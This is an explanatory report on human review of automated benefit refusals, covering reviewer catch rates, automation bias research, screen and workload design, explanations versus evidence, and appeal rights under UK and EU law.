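These results make a good case for letting a well-tested score decide how much human attention a case gets, but they don't show that a benefits agency could cut its work by 44%. The Swedish saving came from dropping second readings, and a radiologist still looked at every examination, whereas the agency would be dropping the only human check. Screening programmes also learn whether a reading was right from biopsies and from cancers that appear later, while the agency has no comparable way to learn that it wrongly refused a claimant who then gave up.

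### The costs that official assessments leave out

Published assessments give an agency little help in estimating costs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for Britain's guidance on automated decisions, estimates that reading the guidance costs £111 per organisation. It also lists the costs of changing internal processes, checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering people's requests, but gives no figure for any of them. It quotes savings of £4.7 million a year in legal advice, but a footnote attributes these to the legislation, not the guidance.

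The assessment has these omissions because it covers only what the guidance adds to existing law, and because evidence is scarce, according to the ICO, which asks organisations to send more. But a deployer that used the assessment as a budget would enter £111 and leave out its reviewers' wages. Canada's questionnaire produces a level and a list of requirements, but doesn't estimate how many officers a department needs to meet them.

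An agency has to work out the rest itself, and costs that never appear on an invoice are the easiest to miss. Reviewing all refusals takes €16,000 worth of reviewers' time a month, but the four full-time salaries come to €19,200 because keeping the queue short requires €3,200 worth of spare time. The 34 errors that reviewers add cost another €13,600, at €400 each. The 180 corrections are worth €72,000, which exceeds these costs by €39,200. If the catch rate were 30%, the corrections would be worth €36,000 and the margin would shrink to €3,200 a month.

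## Designing the reviewer's workload and screen

Reviewing every refusal is worthwhile only if the agency's reviewers catch enough of the wrong ones. The main calculations so far use an assumed catch rate of 60%. The table compares that month with one in which the same four reviewers, still spending 12 minutes on each case, catch only 20%.

| 2,000 refusals reviewed (illustrative) | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
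|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 180 | 60 |
| Errors added | 34 | 34 |
| Errors left of 700 | 554 | 674 |
| Cost of each error removed | €110 | €615 |
| Chance of error above which a review is worth its cost | 6.5% | 18% |

On average 15% of refusals are wrong, which is now below the threshold in the last row. Corrections would be worth €24,000 a month, less than the combined €16,000 cost of reviews and €13,600 of harm from false overrides. The agency would break even at a catch rate of about 25%. Reviewers who defer to the software would probably also make fewer false overrides. If that rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the value of corrections would exceed the combined costs by €4,600 a month.

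Managers could easily overlook the problem because, at the lower catch rate, reviewers confirm 95% of refusals instead of 89%, which might look like a sign of good software.

Each percentage point added to the catch rate corrects three more errors a month and saves €1,200. Each point added to the false override rate creates 17 more errors a month and costs €6,800. The agency can use these two figures to price any change to the reviewers' work. A fifth reviewer, at €4,800 a month, pays for itself if the extra time raises the catch rate by four points. A new screen that makes reviewers more suspicious of every decision could easily cost more than it saves, because they would also override more correct decisions.

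### Why reviewers miss errors

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two kinds of mistake in its summary of earlier research on automation bias. People make an omission error when they don't notice that the software has gone wrong, and a commission error when they follow it without considering evidence against it. R-17, who reviewed the part-time worker's claim, made a commission error. Both incomes were on the screen, but R-17 treated the word "refuse" as a reason to disbelieve the form. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes this as a mental shortcut, in which people follow the recommendation instead of looking for more information. It cites evidence that people take the shortcut less often when their mental load is lighter and when they feel accountable for the decision.

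When errors are rare, confirming refusals without reading them looks sensible. A reviewer who handles 30 refusals a day sees four or five wrong ones. Among refusals the model made with high confidence, only 4% are wrong, or about one in 30. A reviewer who confirms 30 of these without reading them is right about 29 times, and may never hear about the error unless the claimant appeals.

Time pressure changes how people look for errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. Those strategies are reasonable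 when time is short, but they neglect errors in cases that look ordinary.

Reviewers also tire during a long run of cases, and over months they may lose the skill the job requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revive an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more the machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents approve so many requests in a row that they stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on skills comes from people who write essays or code with AI. The warning is plausible for a benefits agency, but the agency can't predict from it how fast its own reviewers' skills would fade.

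Output targets make this worse because they reward reviewers for spending less time on each case, and disagreeing with the software usually takes longer than agreeing. To override the refusal, R-17 might have had to write to the claimant for a payslip, fill in a longer form and explain the decision to a manager. Confirming it took one click, and if the confirmation was wrong, R-17 could point out that the software had made the same mistake.

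### Experiments with risk scores

The best-known experiments on this subject date from 2019 to 2021, and many used risk scores from US criminal courts. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial.

Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to estimate this risk for 25 real defendants each. One group saw a short profile of each defendant, and the other also saw the software's score. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do and paid participants partly for accuracy.

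| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy reward, from 0 to 1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the profile only | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the profile and the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made participants more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. They couldn't tell how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw, and the most confident participants tended to do worse.

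To measure the score's influence on each defendant's case, Green and Chen used

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, t is the average estimate of people who did, and r is the score. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 20%, and people who see it settle on 28%. The influence is (28 − 40) / (20 − 40), or 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, race made almost no difference.

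A benefits agency can take only limited lessons from the experiment because participants saw the same five facts as the model, plus race and gender, and so had very little to add. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a real judge may know relevant things that the software doesn't, and may also react to irrelevant ones such as a defendant's demeanour. Reviewers have a real advantage over the software if they can open a payslip, but if they see only the score and the data behind it, they are in much the same position as Green and Chen's participants.

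A score can also change how people weigh a risk once they have estimated it. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 laypeople, who made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. The score improved their estimates, but it also led them to give risk more weight against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or support for poorer applicants. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%. A benefits reviewer who sees "31% likely to qualify" in large type might likewise start judging whether the claimant is a bad risk instead of whether she meets the legal conditions.

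Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their Dutch experiments, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Among 605 people in the first experiment, those who thought the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more than those who thought it came from a human expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, so officials may have been unusually alert.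 Average figures can hide this kind of bias, so an agency with an acceptable overall catch rate should still check whether the rate is much lower for some groups of claimants.

### A trial with real judges

The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases in Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) set out the method, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed the data further. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random selection of first hearings and decided without it in the rest. The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature.

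Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time, and that having it did not significantly change their rates of false positives or false negatives. This held across gender and race. The researchers estimated that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail unnecessarily.

These judges departed from the software's advice 30% of the time, so they evidently didn't approve whatever it produced. But that rate doesn't show whether they departed from it in the right cases, and they did no better with the PSA than without it. A second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, may help to separate good departures from bad ones. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the trial's data include all the information the judges had when they decided.

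The agency has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, for example with seeded cases. It can't adopt a rate from these experiments because the tasks, the error rates and the information available to the reviewer all differ from the agency's.

### Quotas, breaks and rotation

Suppose the agency's managers double the target from 30 to 60 cases a day, which leaves six minutes for each. Two reviewers can then handle the 2,000 refusals, and the agency saves two salaries, or €9,600 a month. Missed corrections would cancel out that saving if the catch rate fell by eight percentage points. A fall from 60% to 20% would cost the agency €48,000 a month.

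The agency still needs a target, because a growing backlog also hurts claimants whom the software wrongly refused. The agency can use its figure of 12 minutes to decide how many reviewers to hire, without using it to rank them. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on a difficult claim shouldn't have to make up the time by rushing the next four.

If the agency plans extra breaks together with written reasons for every decision, one additional salary pays for both. The written reasons already require a fifth reviewer. Five reviewers have 600 hours a month, and the reviews and reasons take 467. Giving each reviewer two extra 15-minute breaks a day reduces the available time to 550 hours, which leaves them working at 85% of capacity.

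To reduce longer-term fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, training them to recognise signs of fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills. They base these proposals on research into automation and did not test them on reviewers. At the agency, each reviewer could spend one day in five deciding claims from scratch, without seeing the software's output. This takes a fifth of the time available for reviews, but much of it isn't extra work if the claims come from the random audit sample, which somebody has to re-examine anyway.

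### Reviews that take about a second

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It passed mismatches to a doctor, who signed the rejections. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 at a time.

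Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from getting care. That last point is fair, but a patient who has already had the test may be billed for it.

Rejecting 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open and read a patient's file that quickly, so if the figure is right, the doctors cannot have examined most of the files individually. Cigna might reasonably argue that matching a code to a list doesn't require a doctor. But then the decision is automated, and the doctor's signature misleads patients about how it was made.

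An agency can look for the same pattern in its own records by counting the reviews that took less time than opening the documents would, and by looking for groups of decisions with almost the same timestamp. These checks are more useful than the average review time alone, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide many very short ones. Suppose nobody can compare a claim form with a tax file in less than a minute. If 500 of the month's 2,000 reviews took under a minute, the reviewers didn't compare the two in at least 500 claims. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a claim was reviewed properly. R-17's four-minute review was long enough to see both incomes, but the decision was still wrong.

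A screen with no button for confirming several refusals at once can prevent the worst cases of careless review, because the reviewer has to open each refusal. Leaving the button out takes almost no work, but reviewers can still confirm a refusal without reading it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees "refuse" before reading the file tends to start from that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to interrupt this habit with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

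Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing: participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

| Suggestion was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong suggestion |
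|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

In the agency's terms, cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people without any AI did even better. The researchers found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

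Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the two groups with AI scored about the same, 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, these averages imply that people in the forcing designs did about five points worse on those questions, which resembles a rise in false overrides. As a crude estimate for the agency, raising the catch rate by 19 points would be worth €22,800 a month, while raising the false override rate by five points would cost €34,000. Trained officials with documents to consult may well do better than people judging pictures of meals, but the agency should measure both rates before it adopts such a design for every case.

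People also tended to trust and like the system more in the conditions where they caught fewer of its errors, so reviewers' satisfaction with a screen is poor evidence that it helps them. The gains from forcing were larger for participants who enjoy demanding thinking. When the system was wrong, they found the best complete answer in 11% of cases with forcing and 2% without. The other participants found it in 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

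If the queue contains only refusals, every reviewer knows what the software recommended, even if the agency hides the score and the word "refuse". The agency would have to mix in approvals. A queue of uncertain cases already has both, with 800 refusals and 1,000 approvals.

The extra time can be small if the reviewer fills in the written-reasons form before the score appears. R-17 would then have had to enter the claimant's regular income for October and name the document that supported it. The claimant's form and the tax file disagreed, and neither explained the difference, so the sensible next step was to ask for a payslip. Once R-17 had entered an answer, the screen could show the software's figure of €1,650 and prompt R-17 to explain any difference. The agency should keep both answers, because changing a correct first answer to match the software is unusually clear evidence of automation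 bias.

### Confidence figures and explanations

In the meal experiment, reviewers who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Designers often hope that such figures will help reviewers recognize when to be careful. The wording may matter, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which expressing uncertainty in words reduced overreliance.

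In the part-time worker's case, a confidence figure would not have helped in either form. The software calculated 0.31 from an income of €1,650, so R-17 couldn't have told from the score that the income was wrong. The agency can use the score in its routing rule without displaying it prominently to the reviewer. A message such as "the two income figures disagree by €750" is more useful because it gives the reviewer something to check.

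Explanations have a similar weakness. Buçinca and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without examining its content. An explanation that income was the most important factor in the refusal might be correct and would seem convincing, but R-17 would still not know that €750 of the income was leave pay. A reviewer needs the sources side by side, with dates and types of payment, and a link to each document. Building this costs more than adding a paragraph of generated text, and some of the data may have to come from the tax authority. It is still the better investment because a reviewer can check the information.

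Reviewers, even experts, tend to check whatever is easiest to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise AI agents that write code. Some treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test covers only what its author thought to include. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. A green tick labelled "documents complete" on a benefits screen can encourage the same mistake. A reviewer could easily take it to mean that the documents support the decision, when it means only that the claimant uploaded them.

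### Override buttons and the authority to use them

Confirming and overriding should take the same number of clicks and use the same form, and neither button should be preselected. For cases they can't decide yet, reviewers also need a third option that sends the claimant a request for a specific document. Without it, R-17 had to choose between paying a claim that the tax file contradicted and refusing one that might be valid.

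If reviewers use the third button for 200 refusals a month and each request takes five extra minutes, the agency spends 17 hours, or €667, a month. It recovers that money if it corrects two more errors. Some claimants will wait longer for an answer, but for those entitled to the benefit, this is usually better than a quick refusal.

Formal authority to override an algorithm may not be enough. In Poland, managers discouraged job advisers from changing an algorithm's categories. An agency that requires a manager's signature for overrides but not for confirmations also discourages overrides, though less strongly. It could require a signature for neither, or for a random sample of both.

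Reviewers should still have to answer for their decisions, since people who feel accountable tend to examine a case more thoroughly. But if managers ask only about overrides, a reviewer can avoid questions by confirming everything. Managers could instead discuss a random sample of each reviewer's decisions. With five reviewers, ten decisions each per month and 12 minutes per decision, this would take ten hours of a manager's time a month, plus the reviewers' own time.

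Some reviewers override badly, and an agency shouldn't ignore this even if it protects them from penalties. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the software recommended. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The more successful judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. An agency that finds a similar pattern can tell reviewers which facts deserve more weight and remove irrelevant ones from the screen.

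### Keeping reviewers interested for months

Most experiments last less than an hour, but a reviewer does the job every working day. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, the tutors had to read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behaviour. After six weeks they described the work as boring and tedious, although they had plenty of freedom and a manageable load. They didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

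In week nine, the researchers made several changes to the interface and revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting cases with each other. They made less use of a feature for saving cases for later. Even after the revision, the tutors were still unsure whether their work had any effect.

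The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about what the assistant should do. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because somebody in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. At the agency, if one reviewer counts leave pay as regular income and another doesn't, they need a ruling on which is right before a better screen can help them.

The group was very small, used the new interface for only about three weeks, and did a low-stakes task. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many errors the tutors caught. Their results suggest that an agency should tell reviewers what happened to the cases they changed and give them a place to discuss difficult ones. Letting reviewers choose their own cases is riskier in a benefits agency, because the dull or difficult claims may wait longest. The filter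 would suit quality checks better than the main queue.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and concluded that they rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide. In his reading of the evidence, people don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong or correct it when they should. The policies can therefore do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes it acceptable for a government to use software that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who signed.

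The invented agency fits this description at a catch rate of 20%. It can truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that an official reviews every refusal, even though those reviews reduce its 700 monthly errors by a net 26.

Green would keep the reviewers and allow some government algorithms. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why software is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would have to publish both and obtain democratic approval before using the system. Some systems would fail at this stage however many people reviewed their outputs.

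Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about automation bias. They found in their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. These findings address only part of Green's criticism, because judges who avoid deferring to a score by ignoring it still don't correct its errors.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault sometimes made the software display wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the laypeople in most of the laboratory experiments, the staff were experienced and had other information about the family. The study covers only one workplace, but it shows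 that reviewers can disagree with software when it is wrong.

Supporters of human oversight can also argue that much of the discouraging evidence comes from reviewers working in poor conditions, and that reviewers would catch more errors in better conditions. That may be true, and Green's proposal allows for it, since an agency that believes its design works would only have to show this first. A pilot on old claims with known answers could provide much of the evidence before the system affects anyone. The requirement seems reasonable for decisions about people's basic income, though requiring public approval for every minor administrative tool would be slow and expensive.

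The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend entirely on the catch rate. A reviewer who was told to apply the unlawful limits in Colorado's Medicaid software would have confirmed every refusal based on them. The agency's preference for the tax figure creates the same problem. A careful reviewer can notice that this rule gives the wrong result for one claimant, but only the head of claims can change it for everyone else.

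## Building an appeal that can change the decision

After the first review, the agency still refuses 1,786 claims a month, and 120 of those refusals are wrong. Nobody will look at them again unless the claimants appeal. For the part-time worker's appeal to succeed, she had to learn which income figure had led to the refusal, have a payslip that explained it, and get the payslip to someone who could change the decision. A claimant with an equally good case could have failed at any of these steps.

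*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know the reason for a decision, may be unable to check it, may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, may face an appeal body without clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected. Stewart argues that most rules and research on automated decisions deal only with missing reasons, but a clearer explanation does little for someone who wins an appeal and never receives the money owed.

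### Notice and reasons

A notice has to reach the claimant, look like a decision, and tell her how to appeal and by when. Agencies get this wrong by posting refusals in an online account that claimants rarely open, or by putting the appeal instructions on the fourth page. An agency can detect the problem in its own records if, for example, many appeals arrive just after the deadline or one group of claimants hardly ever appeals. Suppose 3% of refused claimants who applied in the main national language appeal, but only 0.5% of those who applied in another language do. The letter is a likely cause, although the first group may also get more help from charities and relatives.

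The reasons given to the part-time worker must be about her case. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a deployer can't just repeat its privacy notice, which describes how the system works in general. For a loan, the regulator suggests giving the data used, the period it covered, the system's decision and the risk factors it identified. The agency's letter to the worker could read: "We counted €1,650 for October, from the tax authority. Your form gave €900. If part of the €1,650 was a one-off payment, please send the payslip."

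When a decision letter gives vague reasons, people often appeal on the wrong point. If most appellants send rent receipts when the dispute is about income, the agency should rewrite the letter before assuming the claimants are at fault. The ICO also warns that unclear information leads people to use their rights unnecessarily, which means more work for the agency.

### The file and the claimant's reply

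Next, the claimant needs the evidence behind the reasons. For a benefit claim, this means the inputs, their sources and the rule used to choose between them. The agency can attach a one-page extract from the decision record to every refusal. Some agencies will be tempted to send only the reasons and make people request the file, which uses up part of their time to appeal. Others will send 200 pages of logs. In both cases, claimants will first see the decisive document when they read the appeal decision. The agency can count how often this happens.

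When the claimant replies, the ICO wants her to be able to give her point of view and supply information that the deployer missed. It also wants the reviewer to consider both the original data and the new material. An online form without an upload button prevents this, as does a rule that only "new evidence" counts when the claimant is arguing that the agency misread the old evidence. It is a warning sign if appeals fail for lack of documents that nobody asked for.

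Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the people challenging the decisions got evidence about how the system had treated them. Most of the cases involved employment, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice or benefits.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
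| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access to evidence were claims against online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 shields from much liability for what their users post. Evidence can't help someone who has no legal claim. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among cases with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. All four people who got a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

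The 9% and 93% success rates are consistent with the idea that people need evidence to win, but they can't establish how many more would win if they had it. Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers decline cases they can't prove and strong cases are more likely to win both disclosure and judgment. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases with access, and they would probably win more often anyway. Stewart's coding of borderline cases also comes close to sorting them by how good they were, because it recorded "partial access" if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system and "none" if their claims stayed general. Stewart did all the coding alone, and two of the paper's tables disagree slightly on how many cases failed.

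### Explanations, counterfactuals or evidence?

The EU's highest court has been fairly favourable to people seeking explanations of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

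A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed a result. The part-time worker's might read, "We would have approved your claim if your income had been €1,200" (an illustrative figure). It is short and true, and the agency can give it without revealing its model. But if she trusts the agency, she may conclude that she should work fewer hours.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse assumes that the decision was right and helps a person get a better one next time. Contestability, as they define it, means giving people information they can use to demand that an existing decision be revoked. People seeking recourse need counterfactuals about things they can change, such as their savings, while people contesting a decision often need counterfactuals about things that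 should not have mattered, such as their race.

A deployer can pick the counterfactual that suits it, which Huang and Grote call "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Sending people every relevant counterfactual isn't practical, because attributes can matter in combination. A hiring model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both white and a man. With three yes-or-no attributes there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

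Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more critical of explanations. They compare three things:

- the truth, meaning whether the claimant really qualifies;
- the decision that her correct data would justify, if the true probability of qualifying given those data is above the threshold;
- the actual decision, which depends on the recorded data and the model's estimate.

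The paper calls a decision normatively contestable if it conflicts with the truth, and epistemically contestable if it conflicts with what the claimant's correct data would justify. It then proves that common explanation methods can't establish either kind of contestability. Suppose the agency's model approves an income of €1,640 and refuses one of €1,650. If similar people deserve similar treatment, one of these decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Sometimes the jump can be right, as when a lender refuses an applicant of 17 and accepts one of 18. The paper reaches the same conclusion about LIME, which estimates how each input pushes the score up or down near a person's case, and Anchors, which finds conditions under which the model's answer hardly ever changes. Each can reveal an error somewhere near the claimant's case without showing that the decision about her is wrong.

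Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a deployer, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that the model used wrong data. For example, correcting the part-time worker's income moves her score across the approval threshold, and the agency could reject this argument only by doubting the model it relies on. Another kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model never considered. For example, a student can produce her drafts if a detector attributes her essay to AI.

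The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting values, and other choices would have produced a model that performs just as well overall but treats some individuals differently. Suppose the agency trains 20 such models, and 12 refuse a claim while eight approve it (illustrative figures). Whichever answer is right, at least eight models are wrong, so a model picked at random from this set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about the claim. This is a good reason to have a person look again, but comparing models assumes that the data are correct. All 20 models would have received €1,650 for the part-time worker, and they might all have refused her.

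Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the different standards of evidence they use. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the weaker kind. A statement such as "You would have got the interview if you were white" should certainly trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds to reverse the decision. An appeal process needs both standards. If the agency demanded proof of error before it started a review, it would shut out claimants who can't get that proof without seeing the file.

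Neither approach deals fully with bad rules. Freiesleben and colleagues hold each deployer to its own principles, which would not have helped the Colorado patients whose benefits system applied unlawful limits. Those patients needed the text of the rule and a reviewer with the power to set it aside.

Stewart's proposal is the most detailed. A person who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access, and could then run about 50 variations of their data through the model version that decided their case. In the paper's example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old applicant called Maria at 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision. Nobody has tried this yet. Applicants could cheat by learning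 which answers get approved, and a company could cheat by building a model that behaves better during tests. To address this, Stewart proposes query limits, access through licensed representatives in sensitive areas such as fraud detection, and unannounced audits.

A benefits agency can get most of the value of a portal without building one. The appeal reviewer can rerun the claim with the claimant's figures and put both the original and new scores in the decision letter. The claimant then gets the test that matters most to her, and a fraudster learns very little.

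### A new reviewer, a standard and a deadline

The person who hears the appeal should not be the one who refused the claim, and should not answer to that person's manager. In the agency, 45 appeals a month at 45 minutes each take about 34 hours, which is too little for a full-time post. Borrowing someone from another office for a week each month is less convenient than having the four reviewers hear appeals against each other, but it is probably fairer. The reviewers would soon learn that overturning a colleague's decision has consequences for them.

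The ICO sets much the same requirements for appeal reviewers as for people who take part in the original decision. It adds that spot checks can't replace the right to human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review. A reviewer who merely repeats the first decision often leaves evidence of it, such as a reason copied from the original refusal or an appeal closed too quickly for anyone to have opened the attachments. Hiding the score and R-17's reason until the appeal reviewer has recorded an answer makes copying harder.

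Reviewers also need a standard. They can decide the claim afresh, or they can ask whether the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The part-time worker would probably win under the first standard and might lose under the second, since R-17 had an official tax record and no payslip. Judges have good reasons to defer to an agency's decisions, but the agency's own appeal reviewers have little reason to do so. The agency could ask them a single question: "On everything now in the file, does this person meet the conditions?" If the agency assigns appeals at random and one reviewer overturns 10% while another overturns 50%, they are almost certainly using different standards. Publishing anonymised decisions helps reviewers become more consistent and lets claimants see which arguments work.

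In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept power partly because they recognise it as rightful, and that accuracy alone doesn't earn a system this recognition. He therefore calls for impartial review with published timelines, and for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. This is a theory of legitimacy, and he does not test whether claimants trust an agency more once it has such a process.

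The time limit has to fit the harm that delay can cause. In Britain, deployers must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month at the latest. They can take two more months if a request is complex or the person has made several, but must tell the person and explain why within the first month. The part-time worker, who appealed on 25 November, waited eight days. Under the legal maximum she could have waited until late February, by which time she might have lost her home. If an agency treats the limit as a target, its decisions will cluster in the last few days, and if it uses extensions to manage its backlog, many of them will be in simple cases.

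### Payments during the appeal, and the remedy

An appeal that takes a month is little use to a driver blocked from a platform for three days, even if the driver wins. The four UK safeguards don't require a deployer to suspend its decisions during an appeal, so the deployer has to choose whether to do so.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that all 45 appellants were already receiving €500 a month and the agency keeps paying them during the month an appeal takes. About 34 of them will lose, so the agency pays out €17,000 that it was right to refuse in order to protect the 12 people who were wrongly refused and appealed. If it later recovers 70% of that money, the protection costs €5,100, or €425 for each of the 12. That may be reasonable for people at risk of eviction but too generous for a minor supplement. The agency should also let claimants decline the payments, because some would rather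 wait than risk a debt.

A claimant can win an appeal and still not get her money, or not have a cancelled rent subsidy restored, if the reviewer closes the case in one program and nobody updates the payment system. The agency should track the time from a successful appeal to the payment and look closely at any case in which a claimant appeals twice about the same data.

### Rights and time limits

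| Source | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest | One month; up to two more if complex or if there are several requests |
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The same kind of decision | An explanation as described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a way to contest | One month; up to two more |
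| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant, adverse decision based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person makes it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | An explanation and a human review; written reasons for blocking an account, at the latest on the day it takes effect | Reply within two weeks |
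| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A platform's decisions on content and accounts | A free internal complaint for at least six months, which software alone may not decide | "Timely" |
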